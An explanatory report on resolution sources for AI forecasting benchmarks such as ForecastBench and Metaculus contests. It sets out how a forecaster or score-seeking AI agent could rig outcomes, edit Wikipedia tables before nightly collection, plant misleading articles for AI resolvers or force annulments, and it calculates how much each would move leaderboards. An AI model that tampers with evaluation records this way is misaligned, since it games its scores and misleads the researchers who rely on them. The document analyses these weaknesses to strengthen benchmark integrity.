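# Integrity of resolution sources when AI systems forecast events they can influence

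## How forecasting questions are settled and how a forecaster could change the answer

A forecasting question asks how likely a stated event is to happen by a stated date. Researchers and contest organisers now put such questions to AI systems, mostly large language models, partly because no training data can contain the answer to a question about next month. A test made of such questions is called a live benchmark. (In a backtest, the events are already settled, and the people running it try to keep later information from the forecaster.) When the date arrives, someone finds out what happened and compares it with the probability the system gave.

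Settling a forecasting question nearly always means checking a source, such as a Wikipedia table, a government database, a news report or a price feed. People with money or a reputation at stake can sometimes alter these sources or the events they report. In some cases, an AI agent (a model that can browse, fill in forms or run code as well as reply with text) can do the same. This can improve a forecaster's score even though the forecast was wrong.

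### One question, from wording to score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a live benchmark. For one of its questions, forecasters give the probability that the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, a town in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. Suppose the forecast is due on June 1, the later date is June 8 (seven days is the shortest gap the benchmark uses), and a model answers 0.7.

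The resolution criterion is the written rule that says which facts make the answer yes or no. Here the answer is yes if the second of two numbers is higher than the first, and a tie means no. The resolution source is the place where the answer is looked up, in this case a daily series from the French weather service, Météo-France, which a data site called DBnomics republishes. The resolver is the person or program that reads the source and declares the answer; ForecastBench uses a script that runs every night. The deadline is June 1 for forecasts and June 8 for the event. The resolution is the answer the script declares, which is yes if the series shows 14.2 degrees for the first date and 15.1 for the second.

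Even this answer depends on a thermometer, a weather service's records, another site's copy of those records and a script. ForecastBench resolves such questions using the latest available data, so a correction by Météo-France in July could reverse an answer declared in June. This policy is sensible for honest corrections, but it also means that a false figure entered in July could still count.

Most questions need more judgment than this one. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and lets only its administrators resolve questions. If they cannot establish what happened, they resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but a key assumption behind the question has failed, they annul it. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. On Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events, the criteria may name a single source, list several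 acceptable ones, or rely on a consensus of credible reporting, according to Polymarket's guide *Resolution Sources*.

Question writers also have to decide whether they are asking about the world or about what a source reports. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives an example of each. The first is when the World Health Organization will announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended, where the announcement itself is the thing to forecast. The second is whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA, where people care about the temperature and NASA is a convenient place to look it up. Metaculus assumes the second kind of interest unless the author clearly says otherwise, and its administrators try to replace a source they judge inadequate. If someone vandalised the NASA page, administrators could look elsewhere, but a script that reads only that address could not.

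### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

Weather forecasters met the problem of scoring probabilities long before AI researchers did. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they forecast something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a remedy. In the form now usual for yes/no questions, the score is

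(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability of yes and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. The model that said 0.7 for Abbeville scores 0.09 after a yes and 0.49 after a no. Someone who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for yes and for no, so it runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are double today's.)

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of yes is p and reports f. The score they should expect is

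p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, reporting 0.9 gives 0.17, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. Exaggeration therefore makes the score slightly worse on average, even though it improves the score when the predicted outcome occurs.

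A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Some natural-looking formulas lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of one in six scores about 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters would learn to overstate their confidence.

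The proof assumes that the forecaster has to estimate p and cannot change it. The computer scientist John McCarthy recalled in a letter (McCarthy, 1981) that he had studied how to pay a weatherman so that he reports the probabilities he really believes. In his 1956 paper on the subject, he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote that assumption and prove that the classical rules generally stop eliciting correct forecasts without it. The assumption is safe enough for a weatherman, but a forecaster who can act on the world can also reduce the leftover term, p(1 − p), which falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. Such a forecaster may therefore score better by planning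 an intervention before forecasting than by honest forecasting alone.

The proof also assumes that o is correct, but o is what the resolver declared, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the resolver gets one answer in twenty wrong at random, and a forecaster is 95% sure of yes. The chance of a declared yes is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so reporting 0.905 gives the best expected score. In effect, a proper score elicits the forecaster's belief about what the resolver will declare. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that such errors can also give forecasters a reason to avoid extreme probabilities under the logarithmic score, another common rule. They cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for resolving machine-written questions with an AI search tool, so the rate in this example is plausible.

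### Three routes to a false or forced answer

Suppose a forecasting question is whether a small town's library will lend more than 10,000 books in March, according to the monthly table on its website. On March 30, the count is 9,870, and a forecaster has given a probability of 0.9.

The forecaster could change the event by going to the library with some friends on the last day and borrowing 140 books. The library really has lent more than 10,000 books, the table is accurate, and any competent resolver will say yes. Nobody has falsified anything, but the forecast is no longer evidence of foresight. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das) models betting markets in which participants directly affect the outcome they are betting on.

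The forecaster could also change the record without changing the event itself. The library keeps its table on a page that volunteers can edit, and the forecaster replaces the true total with 10,120. A resolver who reads only the table will get the answer wrong, but one who asks the library for its loan records will probably catch the edit.

The remaining way to change the answer is to influence the resolver. Suppose the table is correct and lists 600 renewals in a separate column. The forecaster writes to the resolver to argue that renewals are loans, though the criterion excludes them. The resolver then adds the columns and resolves the question as yes. If the resolver is an AI model, the forecaster might post a misleading article where the model's web search is likely to find it.

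How hard it is to deceive a resolver depends on the resolver and on the subject of the question. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) is about AI models used as "oracles", the betting markets' word for mechanisms that declare outcomes. It cites a test in which a system built on a single language model correctly resolved 99.7% of sports questions but only 84 to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. These figures measure overall accuracy, not resistance to deception, but they suggest that a manipulator could more easily mislead a resolver about a ceasefire than about a football score.

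The wording of the criterion can make these cases harder to tell apart. If the library question asks only what the table will show, 10,120 is the right answer under the rule, however it got there. A wrong resolution also does not prove tampering. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, separate manipulation from benign errors such as technical failures and good-faith misreadings of the rules. In their Polymarket data, more than half of the challenges to proposed answers arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified time.

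### What a changed answer is worth

Once a forecast is in, its Brier score can take only two values: (1 − f)² if the declared answer is yes and f² if it is no. The gap between them is

|(1 − f)² − f²| = |1 − 2f|.

The library forecaster gave a probability of 0.9. If the count stays below the threshold, the forecaster's score is 0.81, close to the worst possible. If the question is falsely resolved as yes, the score is 0.01, close to the best possible. The false resolution therefore improves the score by 0.80. The improvement would be zero for a forecast of 0.5 and a full point for a forecast of 1.

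Rivals move too, and some of them move the other way:

| Forecast of yes | Score if declared no | Score if declared yes | Effect of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 better |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 better |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 worse |

The rival who forecast 0.2 had judged the question well and was 0.77 ahead of the library forecaster before the flip. Afterward, that rival is 0.63 behind, a relative swing of 1.4. When the answer changes from no to yes, the gap between two forecasters moves by twice the difference between their forecasts, here 2 × (0.9 − 0.2). A rival who forecast 0.8 gets most of the same benefit, so the relative swing is only 0.2. A flip therefore helps a forecaster most when their forecast is both confident and far from those of their rivals.

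Averaging over many questions shrinks these effects. In a contest with 100 equally weighted questions, a swing of 1.4 on one question moves the gap between two averages by 0.014, and with 1,000 questions by 0.0014. Whether that matters depends on how close the scores are. On the first all-model leaderboard that Karger and colleagues published, the top two entries scored 0.123 and 0.126. One such swing among 100 questions would be enough to erase that gap, while among 1,000 it would take three.

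Other scoring rules penalize confident errors more heavily. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the declared answer. A forecast of 99.9% yes loses almost nothing if the answer is yes and 6.9 points if it is no, while a forecast of 99% loses 4.6 points if the answer is no. Metaculus also has Peer scores, which compare each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It says these always add up to zero, so others lose any points that a false resolution adds to one person's Peer score.

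### Who would want to, and who could

Bettors have the most obvious motive to change how a question is settled. A share in an outcome typically pays $1 if the market declares that outcome and nothing otherwise, so once the truth is clear, the losing shares trade near zero. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme in which a bettor buys those shares and then pushes the settlement towards the losing side. At two cents each, 10,000 shares cost $200 and would pay out $10,000, which leaves up to $9,800 to spend on bribes, edits or persuasion. The bettor may never have heard of AI forecasting benchmarks, but a benchmark that takes its answers from the same page or market will give every model a wrong score.

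Bettors also try to fool one another, which is different from changing the answer to the question. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, recount a $44 million Polymarket contest in October 2024 over whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Someone circulated fake closing credits, and a post from a long-dormant account claimed an interview with the film-makers. The fakes barely moved the price. Even a successful fake would have changed only what people paid for their shares, not whom the film named.

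High accuracy scores can bring AI developers reputation and customers. Karger and colleagues note that developers have financial incentives to exaggerate their models' accuracy on benchmarks, which was one of their reasons for using questions about the future. Leaderboards add another incentive, because first place is worth much more than fifth. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that winner-take-all contests can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe, and Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of one human contest who admitted to playing for the win. Gambling on extreme forecasts also makes tampering more attractive, because |1 − 2f| is largest for those forecasts.

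An AI agent might change the record used to settle a question even if it has no interest in money. Its developers may have trained or instructed it to get the best forecasting score it can, and a wrong forecast scores as well as a correct one if somebody changes the record to match it. An agent that pursues the score single-mindedly therefore has a reason to consider changing the record as well as forecasting accurately.

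An agent that has a reason to alter a resolution source, or the means to, would not necessarily do it. In the baseline runs that Karger and colleagues describe, a model received a prompt, sometimes with news articles attached, and returned a probability. A model in that position cannot edit anything, although the people running it can. An agent with a browser and an account on a publicly editable wiki can edit the wiki, and the useful evidence on whether it would comes from watching agents that have both the access and something to gain. An agent can also spoil a record without trying to improve its score, for example by submitting a form on a live website that it mistakes for a test copy. Removing an agent's ability to write to websites would deal with both deliberate and accidental changes by the agent, but it would not stop a bettor who has an account on the same wiki.

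## ForecastBench: AI forecasts settled by Wikipedia tables and public databases

ForecastBench takes some of its answers from Wikipedia tables, which volunteers can edit much like the library page in the earlier example. Its results now attract wide attention. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It ranks several AI systems about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also charts scores from the ForecastBench leaderboard. A false figure in a Wikipedia table could therefore affect how people with no connection to Wikipedia judge AI models.

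### From question bank to nightly score

At midnight UTC, a program starts collecting new questions and fresh answers from nine sources. Four are forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are Wikipedia, ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), FRED (economic statistics), DBnomics and Yahoo! Finance. Karger and colleagues call questions from the platforms "market questions" and those from the other sources "dataset questions". The program makes dataset questions by filling in templates, asking, for example, whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A language model then sorts the questions by subject and removes poor ones.

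Every two weeks, the program draws a set of questions from this bank, ten days before forecasts are due. This leaves time to survey people when the institute wants a human comparison. AI teams see the questions only at the start of the due date. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, teams have until 23:59:59 UTC that day to upload their answers and may use any method based on a language model.

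A market question requires one probability, that the answer will eventually be yes, while a dataset question requires up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years away. In the original design, each set had 1,000 questions. Half were pairs for which models had to give the probability of every combination of answers, so Karger and colleagues counted about 11,250 forecasts per set. Each set now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

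The question file gives the address of the page where the program will find each answer and, for dataset questions, the resolution dates. Forecasters need this information to make sensible predictions, but an AI agent could also use it to find out which page to edit and when. The organisers publish each team's forecasts a day after submission, so anyone can work out which teams would gain from a particular false answer.

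ForecastBench begins settling forecasts two weeks after submission. It compares them with the latest answers every night and updates the leaderboard. Under the paper's rules, a missing forecast counts as 0.5 on a dataset question and as the crowd's probability on a market question.

### Why Wikipedia counts for more than its share

The question bank described in the paper holds 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions, for a total of 6,435. Wikipedia supplies 428, or 6.7% of the bank. A purely random draw would fill most of the dataset half with ACLED's conflict statistics, so the program aims to take the same number from each source.

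| Dataset source | Questions in the bank | Share of dataset questions in the bank | Share under equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 3,220 | 74% | 20% |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | 12% | 20% |
| Wikipedia | 428 | 10% | 20% |
| FRED | 166 | 4% | 20% |
| DBnomics | 52 | 1% | 20% |

Each source supplies about 50 of the 250 dataset questions in a set. The dataset and market halves count equally towards the overall score, so Wikipedia accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The exact share depends on which forecasts have already reached their resolution dates.

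Equal sampling has a much larger effect on DBnomics, the site that republishes French temperature records. Its 52 questions make up less than 1% of the bank but account for about a tenth of the overall score. Each question set draws 50 of the 52, so anyone planning to interfere with one could be fairly sure that it would appear in the next set.

### A chess rating and a thermometer

One of the paper's survey questions asks whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's Elo rating will, "according to Wikipedia", be at least 1% higher on certain later dates than on July 21, 2024. An Elo rating measures a player's strength from their results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Her last recorded rating was 2,489, so she needed to reach 2,514.

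The International Chess Federation, FIDE, calculates the ratings and publishes them every month. Wikipedia's volunteers copy the leading players' ratings onto a page called "FIDE rankings", and ForecastBench takes its answer from that page. The resolution criterion refers to the value calculated from the page on the resolution date and names no other source. Someone who changed Khademalsharieh's rating on the page from 2,489 to 2,514 at the right moment could change the answer from no to yes, even if she had not played a game. Read literally, the criterion would make yes the correct answer, although FIDE's own list would show that the figure was false.

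The date used for comparison is an even better target, because one false figure on that date could have changed several answers at once. If the page had shown 2,464 on July 21, an unchanged rating of 2,489 would have counted as a rise of just over 1% on every later date.

Even without tampering, the answer depends partly on how promptly volunteers update a table. The first of the later dates was July 28, and FIDE normally issues its lists at the start of the month, so her official rating would have stayed the same all week. If the Wikipedia figure changed in that time, it would most likely be because an editor had belatedly updated it from an old list, corrected an error or introduced one.

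Questions of this kind were still in use in 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether Wikipedia will still list Summer McIntosh as holding a swimming world record on a given date.

The Météo-France questions, such as the Abbeville example, rely on official records that the public cannot edit. Suspected tampering with a Météo-France sensor near Paris, discussed later, suggests that the thermometers may be easier to interfere with. In 2024 the benchmark also asked questions that combined two stations, so one false reading could make those answers wrong as well.

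### How Wikipedia deals with false edits

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of a page, with the time of each edit and the account or IP address that made it. Any editor can restore an earlier version within seconds. A resolver can also check this history to see whether the figure that decided a question was added shortly before the deadline and removed soon afterwards.

Administrators can also protect a page by restricting who can edit it. The most common form of protection on the English Wikipedia blocks accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits, and a stricter form requires 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators usually protect a page only after trouble has started, so a table of chess ratings that has had none may well be open to everyone. A bettor could also prepare an account in advance to meet these requirements.

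Wikipedia editors fix obvious damage faster than subtle errors. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave reported in 2004 that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes. In a test published in 2008, the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted small false claims into articles about philosophers, and editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Both studies are old and neither looked at numbers in tables, but a rating that is 25 points too high resembles Magnus's false claims more than a mass deletion.

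ForecastBench's nightly run starts at a known time, so a false figure might need to survive for only a few minutes to be collected. Repairing the page later would not necessarily correct the answer. The chess table shows current ratings, so a program reading it in October cannot get July's rating from it. The program would have to use the figure it collected in July or the July version in the page's history, and either could contain the false number.

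Wikipedia's editors have also tightened their rules on AI. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to quickly delete articles that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. In March 2026 they barred people from using language models to write or rewrite article text, with limited exceptions for copyediting and translation. Older rules require approval for accounts that edit automatically. These rules give administrators grounds to block an AI agent once they notice it, but an edit that changes a single digit shows none of the usual signs of AI writing.

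There appears to be no documented case of anyone editing Wikipedia to win a bet or improve a forecasting score. This is only mildly reassuring, because a brief change to an obscure table would look like an ordinary mistake or petty vandalism. Someone who didn't know that a benchmark took data from the page would have little reason to connect the edit with a forecast.

### Answers that can still move

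Two choices in the original design allow people to influence scores after forecasts are submitted. The first is the rule, seen in the Abbeville example, that dataset answers follow the latest available data, so someone who failed to change a figure before the resolution date could try again later.

The second concerns market questions, some of which stay open for years. Until the platform declares an answer, the paper's rules score a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, which is a market price or a combination of many people's predictions. The paper's rationale is that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. This scoring also gives the leaderboard results to show before the questions resolve.

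If a model forecasts 0.9 and the market price is 0.6, the model's provisional score is 0.09. If a trader then pushes the price to 0.8, the score improves to 0.01, although nothing has happened in the world. The benefit lasts only while the price stays high and the question remains open. The benchmark also favours heavily traded questions, whose prices are more expensive to move.

A simpler weakness of the rule is that copying the crowd earns an excellent provisional score. Many models receive a crowd forecast with the question, usually one about ten days old. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Anyone who distorted a price on the day the program collected it could therefore distort both the forecasts of models that copy it and the number used to score them.

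### What one false answer would have done in 2024

The paper's comparison of people and AI models shows how much a single answer could matter. It uses forecasts made in July 2024, when the leading models were far weaker than today's, so its ranking is now of historical interest only. These were the top five entries, with lower scores being better:

| Entry | Dataset score (422 forecasts) | Market score (76 forecasts) | Overall |
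|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given crowd forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given crowd forecasts and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given crowd forecasts | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |

The overall score is the average of the two halves. A false yes on a question forecast at 0.9 improves that forecast's Brier score by 0.80, as in the library example. For a market question, the effect on the overall score is

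0.80 ÷ 76 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.005,

and for a dataset question it is

0.80 ÷ 422 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.001.

A false market answer therefore had more than five times the effect of a false dataset answer because it was averaged with fewer forecasts.

One false dataset answer would have been roughly enough to erase the gap between the general public and the best Claude entry, and one false market answer could have erased the gap between the two Claude entries. The best Claude entry would have needed about five false market answers or 28 false dataset answers to catch the superforecasters, assuming their score stayed the same. If the superforecasters had forecast 0.2 on the affected market questions, three false market answers would have been enough, because each would also have worsened their score.

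These calculations treat each forecast separately, but a dataset question usually contributed several forecasts to the table, one for each date. Lowering the chess rating on the comparison date might have changed four answers at once and moved the overall score by almost 0.004. For market questions that were still open, the 0.005 figure would apply only if the platform eventually declared a false answer. Pushing the crowd forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 would have moved the overall score by about 0.0005.

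Chance already made the order of neighbouring entries unreliable. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the best Claude entry, 0.099 to 0.146, is about nine times as wide as the effect of one false market answer. A single false answer could have changed which entry came third, but it would hardly have altered the paper's conclusion that superforecasters were ahead.

### The rules and scores in 2026

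Bastani and colleagues changed the scoring in October 2025 because forecasters who entered at different times had answered different questions. The leaderboard now adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how well forecasters did. Two forecasters who answered the same question get the same adjustment, so it doesn't reduce the advantage that a false resolution gives one over the other.

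On market questions, the adjustment changes who can gain. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code, explains that the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the market's own squared error on the day forecasts were due. If m is the market price that day, a forecaster's adjusted score on the question is

(f − o)² − (m − o)².

This score in effect compares each forecaster with the market. When a false answer turns a no into a yes, the score improves by 2(f − m), where f is the forecast and m is that day's market price. A forecaster who copied the price gains nothing, while one who forecast 0.9 when the price was 0.2 gains 1.4.

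Dominus reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only questions that have officially resolved. The main leaderboard may therefore have stopped scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast. If so, a forecaster could no longer improve its score by pushing up a market price after forecasts are in, though a false final answer would still count toward the score.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

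(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A higher index is better, and always answering 50% earns 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The institute acknowledged the error and explained that the ranking was unaffected.

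By August 2026 the superforecasters had a market score of 75.6 on this index, against 76.6 for a system from the company Cassi AI. The superforecasters' score rested on 57 resolved questions from the 2024 survey, which together counted for as much as their 521 dataset forecasts. If they had put one of those 57 questions 20 percentage points above the market price, and it had been falsely resolved as yes instead of no, their adjusted score would have improved by 0.4 ÷ 57, or about 0.007. That would have raised their market score to roughly 77.1, ahead of Cassi AI's. Any of the survey's 90 market questions that resolve later will carry similar weight. Some of those answers will come from Polymarket, where holders of a digital token can vote on disputes.

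Wikipedia matters most on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. A system can appear there once 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. Around 45 of those would depend on Wikipedia if the dataset sources were sampled equally. If a false Wikipedia entry made one question resolve yes instead of no, a system that had forecast 0.9 would improve its average Brier score by 0.0036, before any adjustment for difficulty. A system has to wait 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, which gives more questions time to resolve. Even so, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that most of these were short-range dataset questions.

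The Forecasting Research Institute still listed Wikipedia and DBnomics among its sources in July 2026 and planned to update the dataset questions that fall. There is no sign of a published correction to a Wikipedia question. A record of Karger and colleagues' code repository from around August 2025 lists three issues labelled "resolution" and two labelled "invalid", but the labels do not connect any of them to Wikipedia.

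## Metaculus and FutureX: live contests settled by people, scripts and AI models

ForecastBench uses a script to collect its answers, but Metaculus has people settle most of the questions in its contests for AI forecasters, which it now runs under the name FutureEval. Developers enter "bots", programs that research each question and submit a forecast without human help. People resolve questions slowly, so researchers who want thousands of questions have started to give the job to AI models.

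### Who writes and settles Metaculus questions

The main FutureEval contest runs three times a year. For summer 2026, Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes. Some questions come from the main Metaculus site, where staff write many questions and moderators select and edit others that users propose. The contest also has its own questions. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, bots had to forecast the average US price of gasoline in April, which the Energy Information Administration later reported as $4.103 a gallon. They also had to forecast where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, according to the US weather agency NOAA.

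Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should name an authoritative source and consider what will happen if it stops publishing. Moderators normally reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Some questions accept any "credible source", which Metaculus' *FAQ* defines as journalism, academic work or information from a body with direct knowledge of the subject, provided there is no significant controversy over its accuracy. Unsourced claims on blogs and social media generally don't count. This definition should protect a question against a single forged web page, but less so against a real news report that someone has pressured a journalist to change.

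Metaculus' administrators have the final say on every answer, with no token vote like Polymarket's. Forecasters who disagree can alert an administrator in the comments, and the *Community Guidelines* encourage them to say how many points they stand to gain. Administrators expect stronger evidence from someone who complains about unclear wording only after a question has closed. The general competition rules, last modified in June 2025, provide no appeal to anyone outside the company (Metaculus, 2025).

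Metaculus can correct a wrong answer later, but it normally leaves prizes unchanged once it has announced the winners. The last answers for the spring 2026 contest were due by the end of May, with payouts planned for June or July. A forger might therefore have to keep a false figure in place, or at least unnoticed, for weeks, whereas a few minutes could be enough on ForecastBench. If the forgery were discovered in August, Metaculus could correct the leaderboard and disqualify the forger, but forecasters who had lost prize money to an honest forecaster who benefited from the false figure would probably not get it back.

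### The missing rule on influencing outcomes

Metaculus's rule about people changing outcomes applies to question writers. According to Metaculus, "questions should avoid being written in a way that incentivizes illegal or harmful acts". It asks writers to imagine a forecaster determined enough to change the answer by acting on the world, and to avoid the question if those actions would be inherently illegal or harmful. The writing guidelines allow exceptions for questions of clear public interest.

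Metaculus's general competition rules contain no clause forbidding participants from influencing an outcome or a resolution source. The terms of use reprinted in its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) did not contain one either. Metaculus can remove anyone it believes has cheated, and it would presumably treat forging a source as cheating. It is less clear what it would do about someone who changed the outcome itself, for example by borrowing 140 library books to make a forecast come true.

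The published rules for bots mostly limit owners' involvement in the forecasting. For example, an owner may not nudge a bot's forecast on a particular question or adjust the bot after previewing its answers to open questions. Each bot must also post its reasoning, and Metaculus can inspect its code. The reasoning or code might reveal that a bot planned to edit a web page, but not that its owner had edited one from another computer.

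Some bots already visit the pages that will settle their questions. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 contest, says the bot takes screenshots of the resolution links and processes them with GPT-5 or BrowserUse, a tool for operating a web browser. This is sensible research, and there is no sign that the bot has altered anything, though browser access may allow it to.

Bot makers have found at least one way to raise their scores without forecasting better. On some numeric questions, the answer had to be a whole number, but the software also accepted decimals. A few makers programmed their bots to put all the probability on whole numbers, which people using the website's controls could not easily copy. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky graph a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to another format when it finds them. Some entrants therefore do look for weaknesses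 in the scoring, although nobody tampered with an answer in this case.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus measures AI progress by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead has almost disappeared:

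| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

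The points come from a logarithmic score. If b is the bot team's probability of yes and p is the professionals', the bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(b ÷ p) if the answer is yes, and
100 × ln((1 − b) ÷ (1 − p)) if it is no.

Suppose the bots forecast 90% and the professionals 80%, and the true answer is no. The bots lose 69 points because they were more confident in the wrong answer. If someone gets the question falsely resolved as yes, the bots gain 12 points instead, a difference of 81 points.

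In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 1,863 points over 93 questions, so the bots would have needed 23 such swings to take the lead. In spring 2026, the professionals led by 124 points over 99 questions, and two swings would have been enough. If the summer comparison also used about 100 questions, the professionals led by only 26 points in total. One question wrongly resolved as yes could then have reversed the result, even if the bots had forecast 57% on it and the professionals 50%.

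An annulment can also change the gap. If the professionals had gained those 69 points in spring and Metaculus had then annulled the question, their average lead would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.56. So someone who couldn't get a false answer accepted might instead try to make the true one impossible to establish. Another annulment would not look unusual, since Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that contest, or 9%.

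A false answer would not change a careful reader's conclusion about the spring result. The 95% confidence interval runs from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so even without interference the teams were too close to separate. A false answer would matter more to the headline and to the bot makers competing for prizes. According to Metaculus, only 60 points separated the bots in seventh and eighth place that season, so a single 81-point swing could have reversed their order.

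### Fifty questions in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Bots cannot win prizes in the Cup, but a high finish is good publicity for the companies that build them.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduces the standings on August 20, near the end of the summer season. A bot called laertes had 661 points and the leading human had 621. If the human had held a forecast of 90% on some question while laertes held 80%, a false yes would have turned the bot's 40-point lead into a deficit of about the same size. AI systems went on to take the top two places, and Agence France-Presse (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, covered the first win by an AI.

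The Cup ranks forecasters by their total points. With more questions, one false answer would shift a score by as much as before, but better forecasters could expect to build larger leads. A forecaster who averages two points more per question can expect to lead by 100 points after 50 questions and by 600 after 300. One false answer worth 81 points would erase most of the first lead but only about 14% of the second.

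### MiniBench and FutureX: answers collected by machine

Metaculus also runs a smaller contest, MiniBench, in which a program writes and resolves the questions. Each round lasts two weeks, has about 60 questions and pays $1,000 in prizes. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* lists the American economic database FRED, Google Trends, stock prices and Metaculus itself among MiniBench's data sources.

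Someone competing for a share of $1,000 would find it very hard to change a national unemployment rate. Google Trends reflects what people search for, so someone who organised enough searches on an obscure topic might change the figure. A question about a future Metaculus crowd forecast might also be manipulated, because the answer depends on what forecasters do. Bots don't normally count towards crowd forecasts, so a bot's owner would have to recruit people or create human accounts, but Metaculus allows only one account per person.

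FutureX draws on a much wider range of sources. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as collecting questions from 195 websites on politics, economics, technology, sport and other subjects. Zhiyuan Zeng, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues introduced the automated benchmark in 2025. A program gathers questions about events in the coming days, and AI agents answer them before the events happen. After each resolution date, the program collects the real answer from the web. The organisers release new questions every week, so agents can get results much sooner than in a four-month tournament.

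The questions come in four levels of difficulty. At the first, an agent chooses one answer from a few options. At the second, it must pick every correct answer from a longer list. The third and fourth levels have open-ended questions, and the fourth covers things that change quickly and are therefore harder to predict. Harder levels count for more in the overall score.

On the first two levels, FutureX scores an agent's answer rather than a probability, which changes how much the agent can gain from a false resolution. A forecaster who said 50% gets the same Brier score whichever way the question resolves, but an agent unsure between two options on a first-level FutureX question gets full marks if its guess matches the declared answer and zero if it doesn't.

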